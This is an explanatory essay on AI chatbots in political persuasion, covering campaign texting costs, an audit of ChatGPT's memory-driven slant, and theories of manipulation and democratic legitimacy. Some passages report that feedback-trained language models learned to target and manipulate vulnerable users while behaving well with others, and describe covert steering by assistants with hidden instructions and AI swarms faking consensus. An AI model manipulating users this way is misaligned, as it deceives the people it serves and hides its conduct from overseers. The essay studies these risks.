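### Campaigns that text voters

Campaigns can use AI to start political conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how a growing number of midterm campaigns used it to converse by text. The campaigns supplied approved material and instructions, and the AI could then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters cared about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who used the technology, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but saw it as another way to listen to voters.

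A campaign can choose which groups of voters to text, but the voters decide whether to reply. Persuading a group that rarely replies is therefore expensive, even if its members are easily persuaded.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated what persuasion by chatbot would cost:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ effect per contact**

In a survey experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after a conversation with a chatbot. At that rate, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

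| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Facebook's parent company Meta, no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because Chen and colleagues cut the video's survey effect to 1% of its size, the lowest of the twelve expert guesses, but left the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% outside the survey, persuading a voter through unpaid Meta conversations would cost about $526. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and their figures don't establish that chatbots are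 cheaper.

Better models would lower the chatbot's cost somewhat. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, run in August 2025, newer chatbots shifted views on the same immigration policy by about 20 percentage points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall from $74 to about $50. That drop is much smaller than the change from varying the discount.

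Recruitment also limits how many people a chatbot can persuade. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. These "votes" are support for a policy in a survey, and a candidate in a well-known race would probably gain fewer.

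The cost of reaching people can differ between groups that are equally persuadable. If older people answered a campaign's advertisement half as often as younger people, each conversation with them would cost about twice as much, and the chatbot would have to shift their views twice as much to be equally cost-effective. Text messages may produce a different response rate from Meta advertisements, so the figures from 2025 are a poor guide to what the midterm campaigns paid.

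### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers. ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so an answer may reflect the job or the worries about crime that the user mentioned before. This can happen even if nobody has decided to tailor political messages.

The Algorithms+Elections Project tested how much ChatGPT's memory changes its political answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics in a survey that ChatGPT did not receive. They then installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to send ChatGPT a set of questions about candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

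The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The models received the four answers in random order and were not told which ones used memory.

Repeating the question matters because ChatGPT's wording varies from one answer to the next. Suppose a Democrat's two answers without memory score 0 and 0.4, and the two with memory score −0.6 and −0.2. Answers under the same setting differ by 0.4 points and answers under different settings differ by 0.6 on average, so memory adds 0.2 points beyond ordinary variation. It also moves the average score from 0.2 to −0.4, which is 0.6 points towards this person's party.

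In the audit, memory added 0.12 SD of difference beyond ordinary variation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources cited.

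Some individual answers changed much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked whom to support for the Senate. The judges scored one answer without memory at 0. One answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges scored it at −3. Large shifts like this can happen, but the average is a better guide to what most users see.

The researchers warn that the results are preliminary and may change. The sample was small and included only people willing to install the extension. Political scientists wrote the questions, but in real life a Democrat and a Republican would probably ask different ones, which could widen the gap between the answers they get. The ratings also depend on AI judges, although the judges could not see the memory setting, so their own political leanings could not easily explain the result.

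The audit measured answers and did not test whether anyone changed their mind. Each participant read all the answers before sharing them, so a survey afterwards could not have separated the effects of the two settings. The 0.10 SD also can't be compared with the 0.034 SD from the covert experiment, because the first is measured against the spread of slant among answers and the second against the spread of opinion among people.

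If slanted answers affect people, they are more likely to strengthen existing views than to convert opponents. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society, saying that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Many partisans already rate their own candidate near the top of the scale, so they could become more certain or more likely to vote without a survey of candidate preference detecting the change.

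What users are told can also depend on their language and which chatbot they use. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers about 63 midterm races. Accuracy differed substantially between AI platforms, and answers to questions in English differed significantly from answers to questions in Spanish. Two voters with the same politics in the same district could therefore receive different facts about the same candidates.

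## Arguments about fairness and manipulation

Critics of uneven AI persuasion make two separate complaints. One, about fairness, is that companies and campaigns owe extra protection to the people their AI persuades most. The other is that some AI persuasion is manipulation, which could be wrong even if it affected everyone equally. People often change their views more when they have more to learn, so a larger effect on one group doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged that group. This makes the fairness complaint weaker than it first appears. The manipulation complaint is strong when an AI makes false claims or its operator conceals its purpose, but it is much harder to judge when a campaign sends an honest argument only to people who are bad at resisting persuasion.

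### The case for special protection

The fairness argument has four premises:

1. The same AI moves some groups further than others.
2. A group that moves further is more open to serving other people's aims.
3. The companies and campaigns that deploy the AI can foresee this difference and reduce it.
4. Anyone who can foresee and reduce such a risk owes protection to the people who face it.

If all four are true, deployers owe extra protection to the groups their AI moves most.

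There is some evidence that AI persuades some groups more than others. People who trust AI more have tended to change their views more, as have opponents of the candidate an AI promotes. But concerns about discrimination are usually about other groups, and there is no clear evidence of differences by gender, ethnicity or education. The argument for protecting a group also requires a difference that holds across subjects. A group that is persuaded more on drug policy but less on immigration has no general need for protection.

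It is more doubtful that moving further leaves a group open to other people's aims. If a chatbot accurately describes a study of rent caps, someone who has never heard of the study may move a long way, while someone who read it last year won't move at all. This doesn't make the first person gullible. A better sign of vulnerability is whether people move as far for bad arguments as for good ones. Here is an invented example, in points:

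| | Shift after a sound argument | Shift after a misleading argument |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12 | 4 |
| Group B | 6 | 6 |

In a trial that used only sound arguments, group A would appear twice as persuadable as group B, but group B is more open to a dishonest campaign. To find out which real groups resemble B, researchers would have to randomly vary argument quality and compare the effects within each group.

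Philosophers also link vulnerability to people's traits and circumstances, not only to how much their opinions change. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) suggests that a lack of social or political power makes people easier to manipulate. People with less intellectual sophistication may be easier to trick, and people in financial or emotional desperation may be easier to pressure. The chatbot trials often recorded participants' education but seldom recorded anything like desperation.

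Whether a deployer can foresee a group difference depends partly on its resources. Detecting the 4-point age gap in the rent-cap example takes about 4,900 participants, which a large AI company could afford to recruit and a local campaign probably could not. Even a large company could miss some problems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and target those vulnerable to manipulation, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving appropriately with the rest. Further safety training helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

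The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that people have special responsibilities towards those who are vulnerable to their actions. His argument supports a duty to protect people from harm, but not from every foreseeable change of mind. A teacher can foresee that a lesson will change beginners' views more than experts' views, and still has a duty to teach the beginners. The fairness argument is therefore most convincing when the persuasion is misleading. A company that knows its chatbot makes false claims, and knows which users are most likely to believe them, has an especially strong duty to those users to correct the chatbot.

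### When the group that moves less loses out

When an AI corrects a falsehood, the group it persuades less is worse off. Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories less among people who distrusted AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT weakened an economic belief that most economists reject, but less so among people who had read that it was biased against their party. A warning meant to protect people from persuasion can therefore also make corrections less effective.

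Whether being persuadable helps or harms a group therefore depends on what it hears. If p is the share of arguments that are sound, and the rest are misleading, then:

**average shift towards the truth = p × shift after sound arguments − (1 − p) × shift after misleading arguments**

With the invented figures above, the results are:

| Share of sound arguments | Group A (points towards the truth) | Group B (points towards the truth) |
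|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.8 | −3.6 |

Group A does better in every row. If a warning halved the group's response to all arguments, its gain when 80% of them are sound would fall from 8.8 points to 4.4, so the warning would harm the people it was meant to protect.

Better protection would help people respond less to bad arguments without responding less to good ones. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The lesson made them less susceptible to persuasive AI overall, but they also tended to view ethical AI recommendations more positively, which suggests they weren't simply rejecting everything.

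Many political questions have no correct answer against which to measure a shift in opinion. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that can cover these questions. He would treat an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. He wants researchers to be able to create these conditions, or at least approximate them.

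Researchers could apply this standard to groups by having a chatbot argue for a rent cap, then giving a random half of participants the best evidence on both sides and a week to reflect. If the extra evidence led one group to abandon its new view much more often than another, that group would have the stronger complaint, even if it had moved less initially. The other half of the participants would show how much of the chatbot's effect fades on its own.

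The reverse complaint doesn't justify every method of correcting people. Tarsney gives the example of an AI that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. He thinks AI shouldn't be paternalistic in this way, at least for the foreseeable future, because someone would have to decide which beliefs and values it should promote.

### Averages, individuals and condescension

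A group's average does little to predict how far any one member will move. Suppose the rent-cap argument moves younger residents 10 points on average and older residents 6, and that individual effects within each age group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A randomly chosen older resident will then have moved further than a randomly chosen younger one about 39% of the time. Protecting only younger residents would therefore miss many older residents who need protection and cover many younger ones who don't.

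The 39% figure depends on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 8%. Researchers can only estimate the true spread indirectly.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an AI moved 2% of its users by 30 points and the rest not at all, the average effect would be 0.6 points. A company that checked only averages, even separately by age or party, could easily miss this. Group comparisons are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for deciding who deserves protection.

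Special protection can also be condescending. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article on doctors and patients, reports the philosopher George Tsai's view that even a rational argument can be paternalistic if it conveys that the listener can't reason alone. A warning shown only to older people could send the same message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's related criticism of two economists who wrote about manipulative marketing. She accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because they were too quick to suspect manipulation when consumers made choices the economists thought irrational.

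Blocking an argument from reaching a group would be worse than giving the group a condescending warning. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, since both take away people's agency and replace their choices with those of outsiders who are likely to know less about their lives. A regulator who stopped chatbots from discussing rent caps with people who trust AI would face the same objection as the campaign.

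The objection that protection is condescending is much weaker when the protection covers everyone. Making a chatbot more accurate insults nobody, and it helps most where people are most likely to believe errors. Telling all users that a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them gives them more information and leaves the decision to them. Special measures for one group would need evidence that general measures had failed to protect it and that its members would welcome the help, but the trials on warnings provide evidence of neither.

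### Three accounts of manipulation

A campaign that treats every group equally could still manipulate all of them. Researchers disagree about where manipulation begins, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes a common classification in bioethics that counts everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. This definition is too broad to help much in judging whether a chatbot is manipulative.

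Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They object to it mainly because it threatens autonomy, the ability to act for one's own reasons. Critics reply that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though their targets know what is happening. Defenders answer that someone who notices the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so giving in is still their own decision, though a poor one.

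Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* quotes Wilkinson's definition of manipulation as influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". If "bypasses" means avoiding thought altogether, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing counts. If it means any influence that isn't purely rational, graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking count, although few people would call them manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests AI models using a narrower version, which requires deliberate interference with people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information.

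According to Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states faulty. Beliefs are faulty when they are false, attention when it goes to things that don't matter for the decision, and emotions when they don't fit the situation. A campaign that uses true stories to frighten voters about a trivial risk would therefore be manipulating them. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to include pressure that makes people act against their better judgement.

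Philosophers who hold views like Noggle's disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. A campaigner who sincerely repeats a false statistic isn't manipulating anyone if the standards are the campaigner's own, but might be if they are objective.

This matters for AI, which may have no intentions or sincere beliefs. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), Graff argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume an intention or attitude that is often missing when an algorithm decides what people see. Michael Klenk makes a similar objection to accounts based on trickery in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025). He earlier proposed that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether a method gives people good reasons. Under that definition, a company could be guilty of manipulation if it released a chatbot without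 checking how it persuades people. Tarsney avoids the problem by judging an AI's statements by their effects on people.

### Four test cases

The accounts can be compared on four invented campaigns for the rent cap:

- **Open and accurate.** A campaign's chatbot tells voters that it supports the cap and gives accurate evidence for it.
- **Open, with false claims.** The same chatbot adds invented statistics.
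- **Covert steering.** An assistant that people use for household budgeting has secret instructions to make favourable remarks about the cap.
- **Selected audience.** The open and accurate chatbot contacts only people who, according to the campaign's data, resist arguments poorly.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass or subvert reasoning? | Does it induce faulty mental states? |
|---|---|---|---|
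| Open and accurate | No | No | Only if one-sided evidence misleads |
| Open, with false claims | Partly: people don't know that the evidence is false | Yes | Yes |
| Covert steering | Yes | Probably | Yes: a false belief that the assistant is neutral |
| Selected audience | Only the selection is | Depends on why people move | Depends on what people come to believe |

Even an accurate argument can mislead by leaving things out. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* points out that persuaders select the reasons they give, and argues that someone can offer genuine reasons in a way that leads people into mistakes. The open chatbot reduces this risk by stating which side it is on, so voters know to look elsewhere for the other side. To show that it misled them anyway, critics would need evidence that many voters abandon their new view once they hear the opposing case.

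False claims are the easiest case to condemn. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) argues that deception always harms the process by which people decide, whatever the outcome. Intention complicates the judgment, because a chatbot can invent a statistic without anyone wanting it to. In the British trials, instructing GPT-4o to supply facts made its claims less accurate, although the researchers hadn't asked it to lie. This may be excusable under accounts that require a deliberate manipulator, but it would not be under Tarsney's.

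It also matters whether the false claims helped persuade voters. In the same trials, instructing a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. If voters would have changed their minds just as much without the invented statistics, the campaign has given them false beliefs about housing but hasn't used those beliefs to change their opinion of the cap. An experiment could test this by giving some people the same argument without the false claims. Unequal accuracy can be unfair even between equally persuadable groups. In the American election trial, for example, the pro-Trump AI made less accurate claims than the pro-Harris one.

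Covert steering is manipulation on the hidden-influence account even if everything the assistant says is true. It also interferes with reasoning, because people can't allow for a bias they don't know about. If they knew the assistant favoured the cap, they would give its evidence less weight.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan argues that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a relationship. People reasonably expect a budgeting assistant, unlike a rival party's canvasser, to work for them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies manipulative tactics in conversations with AI, likewise treats a gap between stated and hidden intentions as a sign of manipulation. It considers separately whether the influence is wrong, which depends partly on whether it benefits the user.

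Covert steering may have little effect. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, it moved opinion by about one percentage point. A small effect limits the harm but doesn't make the attempt acceptable. The slight tilt that ChatGPT's memory gave to political answers is harder to classify, because there is no evidence that anyone intended it. On Klenk's account, the classification would depend on whether the company had taken enough care to prevent the tilt.

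### Choosing people because they resist poorly

The selected audience receives exactly the same argument as the audience of the open and accurate chatbot, so any wrong the campaign has done must be in how it chose whom to contact.

The idea of exploitation helps explain how that could be wrong. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which is possible without lying to them or harming them. Someone who demands a fortune to rescue a drowning swimmer exploits the swimmer, who may still be glad to pay. A campaign that contacts people because they seldom question what they hear also takes advantage of a weakness, and it would have the same reason to choose them if its argument were bad. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, which could include this campaign.

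Jongepier and Wieland (2022), in *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means*, argue that manipulative microtargeting is wrong because it treats people purely as instruments. They think an objection based on harm depends too much on whether the harm happens. Their argument would apply even if a campaign changed nobody's mind.

Selecting which arguments people see can also mislead them. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) imagines Peter, an honest politician who uses only rational, evidence-based arguments but shows each voter just the ones most likely to persuade them. The voters assume they have seen more or less his whole case. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people expect one another to be as informative as the purpose of their conversation requires. Peter secretly violates this expectation, so voters get a false impression of what he stands for even though he never lies.

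Mitchell's argument doesn't fully cover the rent-cap campaign, because the campaign's chatbot could give everyone it contacts the complete case. But Peter also avoids voters who will never agree with him, partly because they might start preparing objections. The rent-cap campaign similarly contacts only people who rarely object, which keeps its argument away from those most likely to find its flaws and point them out to others.

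Defenders of the campaign can reply that every voter it contacts gets an accurate argument from an open advocate. Sending the same message to everyone would have been acceptable, and leaving out some voters doesn't make the message less accurate for the rest. All campaigns with limited budgets concentrate on people they expect to persuade. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes an independent right, and it is hard to say what right an accurate argument infringes. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, blames the surroundings in which people encounter such arguments, which suggests that the same selection might be harmless elsewhere.

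Both sides have a point, because people can be easy to persuade for two different reasons. Some change their minds because the facts are new to them, and contacting them first is no worse than teaching beginners before experts. Others accept whatever they hear, and a campaign that targets them for that reason is exploiting them.

A campaign's data may not show whether people changed their views because they had something to learn or because any argument would have moved them. The earlier example could include a group C, whose members move 14 points after any argument, accurate or misleading. A campaign that tested only accurate arguments would see shifts of 12 points in group A, 6 in group B and 14 in group C. It would choose group C without knowing that misleading arguments move its members just as far. If it also tested misleading arguments and chose group C because those worked too, it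 could no longer claim to be looking for people with something to learn.

The exploitation argument therefore needs evidence that the targeted people respond to bad arguments almost as much as to good ones. Mitchell's argument needs evidence that voters believe a campaign's messages present its whole case, which a survey could provide. Jongepier and Wieland's argument needs evidence of how the campaign saw voters, such as the instructions it gave the people who built its targeting software, but not of how voters reacted.

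## Arguments about democratic legitimacy

A chatbot could be honest with every voter and still tilt an election if one side's supporters are easier to persuade. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that objections to AI's effects on society as a whole are stronger than objections to its effects on individuals. Whether uneven persuadability makes an election less legitimate depends on what makes any election result legitimate. Philosophers have variously pointed to equal opportunity for influence, fair public debate and fair procedure alone. AI persuading one group more than another is not objectionable in itself under any of these views, but some of the possible causes are objectionable under the first two.

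An election result is legitimate, roughly, if it gives the winners a right to govern that the losers should accept. This is a weaker standard than justice, so an election can be unfair in some ways and still be legitimate.

### Equal opportunity for influence

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that democracy treats people as equals by giving each of them an equal say in collective decisions. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks equal votes aren't enough to treat people as equals. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, explains that Kolodny also wants people to have equal informal opportunities, meaning resources such as money and free time that they can use to inform themselves or influence other people's votes. Brown adds reach on social media to these resources, citing a study of Twitter in which the top 1% of users received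 far more attention than the other 99% combined.

Brown's test for equal opportunity is that two people with the same ambition and talent for political communication should be equally likely to get an audience's attention. The audience need not be equally likely to agree with them. A campaign therefore doesn't lack equal opportunity merely because its opponents' supporters are hard to persuade.

Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, also writes that most people who receive political messages have little time for politics and rely on what they learn at school, at work and from friends. He imagines a society of employers, whose jobs require them to follow law and politics, and employees, whose jobs don't. The employees are no less intelligent, but they get less practice telling good political information from bad. If richer people also pay for most political messages, they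 have an advantage both in spreading information and in judging it. Black (2024), in *AI and Democratic Equality*, similarly argues that democratic equality requires a fair distribution of knowledge and of free time, including time free from surveillance.

Christiano argues that uneven persuadability violates political equality when a group is persuaded more because its circumstances have left it less able to judge what it hears, and the people persuading it have conflicting aims. He wouldn't count it as a threat to equality if the group's members had every opportunity to inform themselves but didn't. He calls his argument extremely speculative, and the chatbot trials support it only weakly. AI outperformed human persuaders by a wider margin among people who knew less about an issue, but there is no clear evidence of a difference by education, and the trials didn't test whether people's jobs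 explain their responses.

### Fair public debate

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it through a lawful process of discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, that process includes both formal debate in places such as parliaments and unplanned conversations among ordinary citizens. Later deliberative democrats, such as Joshua Cohen, also expect citizens to justify laws to one another with reasons that others can accept.

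Discussion is supposed to change people's minds, and it will change some more than others. On this view, uneven persuadability is objectionable only if something other than the quality of the reasons causes it, such as false claims that one group had no chance to hear corrected. People are bad at correcting such claims on their own. In the British contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In a public debate, an opponent or a journalist might point out the error, but neither is present in a private chat.

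AI can also mislead people about what their fellow citizens think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that coordinated AI agents could infiltrate online communities and create the appearance of a consensus. People who trust the opinions of others like them might then go along with a view because they wrongly believe most of those others hold it.

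Critics of Habermas reply that people in a diverse society will never all agree, however well they debate. No real election would fully meet his standard, with or without AI. Deliberative democrats can more usefully ask whether AI brings public debate closer to that standard or moves it further away.

### Fair procedure alone

According to pure proceduralism, a result is legitimate if a fair procedure produced it, whatever the quality of the result. In the simplest form of this view, a procedure is fair if every adult can vote, votes have equal weight and officials count them honestly. Differences in how easily groups are persuaded can't violate these conditions, however large the differences are.

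AI could violate democratic procedures by interfering with voting. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated phone call that used a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. If an AI gave everyone the wrong polling date and one group was more likely to believe it, uneven persuadability would become a procedural problem.

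The simplest version of proceduralism holds that a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. The philosopher David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also a fair procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes several replies. One is that voting, unlike a coin flip, treats citizens as equals. Another, from Fabienne Peter, is that a good democratic process also exposes claims to criticism. These are reasons to prefer voting to a coin flip, but they also bring back concerns about equality and debate, so only the simplest version of proceduralism can completely ignore differences in how easily AI persuades different groups.

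### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

Even if both sides have equal access to AI, it can change an election result when it persuades one side's voters more often than the other's. This weakens a common reply to all these worries, that the two sides' efforts will cancel out. Suppose an election is tied between camps A and B, with 500,000 voters each. In each camp, 5% of voters, or 25,000 people, have one conversation with the other side's AI. Of those contacted, 4% in camp A switch sides, compared with 2% in camp B. Camp A loses 1,000 voters and gains 500, so it ends 1,000 votes behind, with 499,500 to camp B's 500,500.

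In general:

**change in margin = 2 × (contacts in A × switch rate in A − contacts in B × switch rate in B)**

The 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Switches from A to B | Switches from B to A | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 towards B |
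| Twice as many people in camp B have a conversation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Half of each camp has a conversation | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 towards B |
| Two-thirds of switchers return before polling day | 333 | 167 | About 333 towards B |

A shift of 1,000 votes is 0.1% of the million cast, so it would decide only a very close election. But the two campaigns cancel out only if the number of conversations multiplied by the switch rate is the same for both. If both campaigns hold ten times as many conversations, the gap becomes ten times as large.

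Equal access is also hard to achieve because some models are more persuasive than others. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Two campaigns with the same budget could therefore get quite different results if they used different companies' models.

If 750 voters switched in each direction, the margin wouldn't change, but 1,500 people would have changed their votes. If false claims persuaded them, deliberative democrats would still object, because misleading a voter on one side doesn't make up for misleading a voter on the other.

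An imbalance in persuasion matters more if it always favours the same side. Political philosophers worry about persistent minorities, groups that repeatedly lose votes and so never get to shape their society. A political group that was easier to persuade on every issue might end up in a similar position. But neither American party has proved consistently easier for chatbots to persuade, so an imbalance in one election could easily reverse in the next.

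### Uneven response has always existed

Defenders of AI persuasion can argue that if elections were legitimate despite earlier forms of unequal influence, the uneven effects of chatbots need not make them illegitimate. Some groups responded more than others to speeches, newspapers and canvassers long before AI. *On Democratic Equality* points out that dominant groups can shape the views of subordinate ones through their status and their influence on education and culture. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that discussion inevitably gives more influence to people who are better at arguing, and concluded that equal political power can't be a requirement of fairness in itself.

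Political influence would be unequal even in an election without chatbots, so critics of AI need to show that it makes influence more unequal. The long history of unequal influence doesn't justify it, and people who care about political equality have usually objected to the older forms too.

Camp A's supporters may also have switched more often because they had weaker reasons for their view. If many of them supported a rent cap because they wrongly believed it would lower their taxes, an AI that corrected the mistake would change more minds in camp A than in camp B. Making the two switch rates equal would then mean withholding a relevant fact from some voters.

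The same 1,000 switches could therefore be harmless or objectionable, depending on their cause:

| Why camp A's supporters switch more often | Equal influence | Public debate | Simplest fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had weaker reasons for their view | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| They have had less chance to learn to judge political claims, and B's campaign exploits this | Objection | Objection | No objection |
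| B's AI makes more false claims | Objection if camp A is less able to check them | Objection | No objection |
| The maker of the best AI lets only B's campaign use it | Objection | Objection if it keeps A's case from being heard | No objection |

Vote totals can't show which row applies, and nobody can say which camp had weaker reasons overall without judging the issue the camps disagree about. A government that made this judgement to decide whose persuasion to restrict would be taking sides in the election.

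### Control by a few companies

Only a few companies make the most capable models, which may be the most important difference from earlier campaigning. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's maker can decide which positions it will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to it. In the two-camp example, if the maker stopped its model from arguing for camp A, A's campaign might have to use another that is half as persuasive. Only 250 people would then leave camp B, and the margin would move by 1,500 votes instead of 1,000. Voters can't vote out the company's managers. Vargiu and Nai therefore consider "who controls this capacity?" a fundamental question for law and philosophy.

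Owners of technology companies have already used their control to promote themselves. Brown cites a report that in 2023 Elon Musk had engineers at X, formerly Twitter, change its algorithms to show his posts to all users. An AI company could favour one political side less visibly, perhaps without meaning to. Summerfield and colleagues warn that even a weak political bias could matter when very many people use the same model.

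Reliance on one model could also make voters' mistakes more alike. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in probability, shows how this could make majorities less accurate. Suppose each of 10,000 voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies. A majority will then choose the better one about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If everyone follows a single AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, even though each voter's own chance of being right has risen from 51% to 90%. Real voters are far from independent because they already share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so the majority has less accuracy to lose than this example suggests.

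Competition between AI companies limits this control, as do models that anyone can download. Newspapers and television stations also have few owners. The concern is greatest where one model is much more persuasive than the others and its maker restricts who can use it for politics.

### Scale and low cost

A message with a one in a thousand chance of changing someone's decision will change about 10,000 decisions if it is sent to 10 million people. Cheap AI makes it possible to hold conversations on that scale without the large numbers of staff or volunteers that campaigns previously needed.

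*Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model to study how a powerful elite would use cheap persuasion. The elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion, but it doesn't know which policies it will want in future. The model predicts that the elite will push society towards an even split, because a divided public is cheaper to swing when the elite changes its mind. To get a majority, the elite has to win over more than 40% of the population if 90% oppose a policy, but just over 1% if 51% oppose it. The model also predicts that society will divide faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

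This is a prediction about incentives, and it assumes that the elite can move opinion whenever it spends enough. In everyday use, the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinion by only about one percentage point in eight weeks. A shift that small would make no difference to a policy that 90% of people oppose, but it could matter in an evenly divided society.

The low cost of AI persuasion could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They also note that campaigns with persuasive chatbots still need access to the platforms where people talk.

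### Not knowing what others were told

Opponents can hear a candidate's speech and reply to it, but a chatbot can tell each of a million voters something different, and none of them can easily find out what the others heard. Christiano doubts that this is entirely new, since he doesn't know how advertisers choose what he sees on television either. He thinks algorithms differ from older campaigning mainly in their speed, their precision and the amount of data they use.

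But rival campaigns can watch a television advertisement even if they don't know why a station showed it. Christiano's own theory gives a reason to care about this, because it holds that people need to be treated as equals by their society and to be able to see that they are. If chatbots gave everyone equally accurate answers but nobody outside the companies could check, citizens would have to trust that they were being treated equally.

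Secrecy could also damage confidence in a legitimate result. In the two-camp example, nobody could identify the 1,500 people who switched because of a chatbot, so camp A could neither prove nor rule out that AI had caused its defeat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite earlier research in which people largely saw AI use in campaign outreach as violating political norms. Voters on the losing side who feel this way may reject a result even if AI had no measurable effect on it. Their distrust wouldn't make the result illegitimate on any of the three views, but it could make the country harder to govern.

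### Informing people whom campaigns ignore

Campaigns spend their limited money on people who seem likely to vote and open to persuasion, and tend to neglect everyone else, but a chatbot can answer questions from anyone who uses it. *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, a 2025 review by Summerfield and colleagues, suggests that AI could help voters learn about the issues that concern them and which parties represent their interests. It also suggests that tailored messages could increase participation and draw attention to topics that matter to minority voters.

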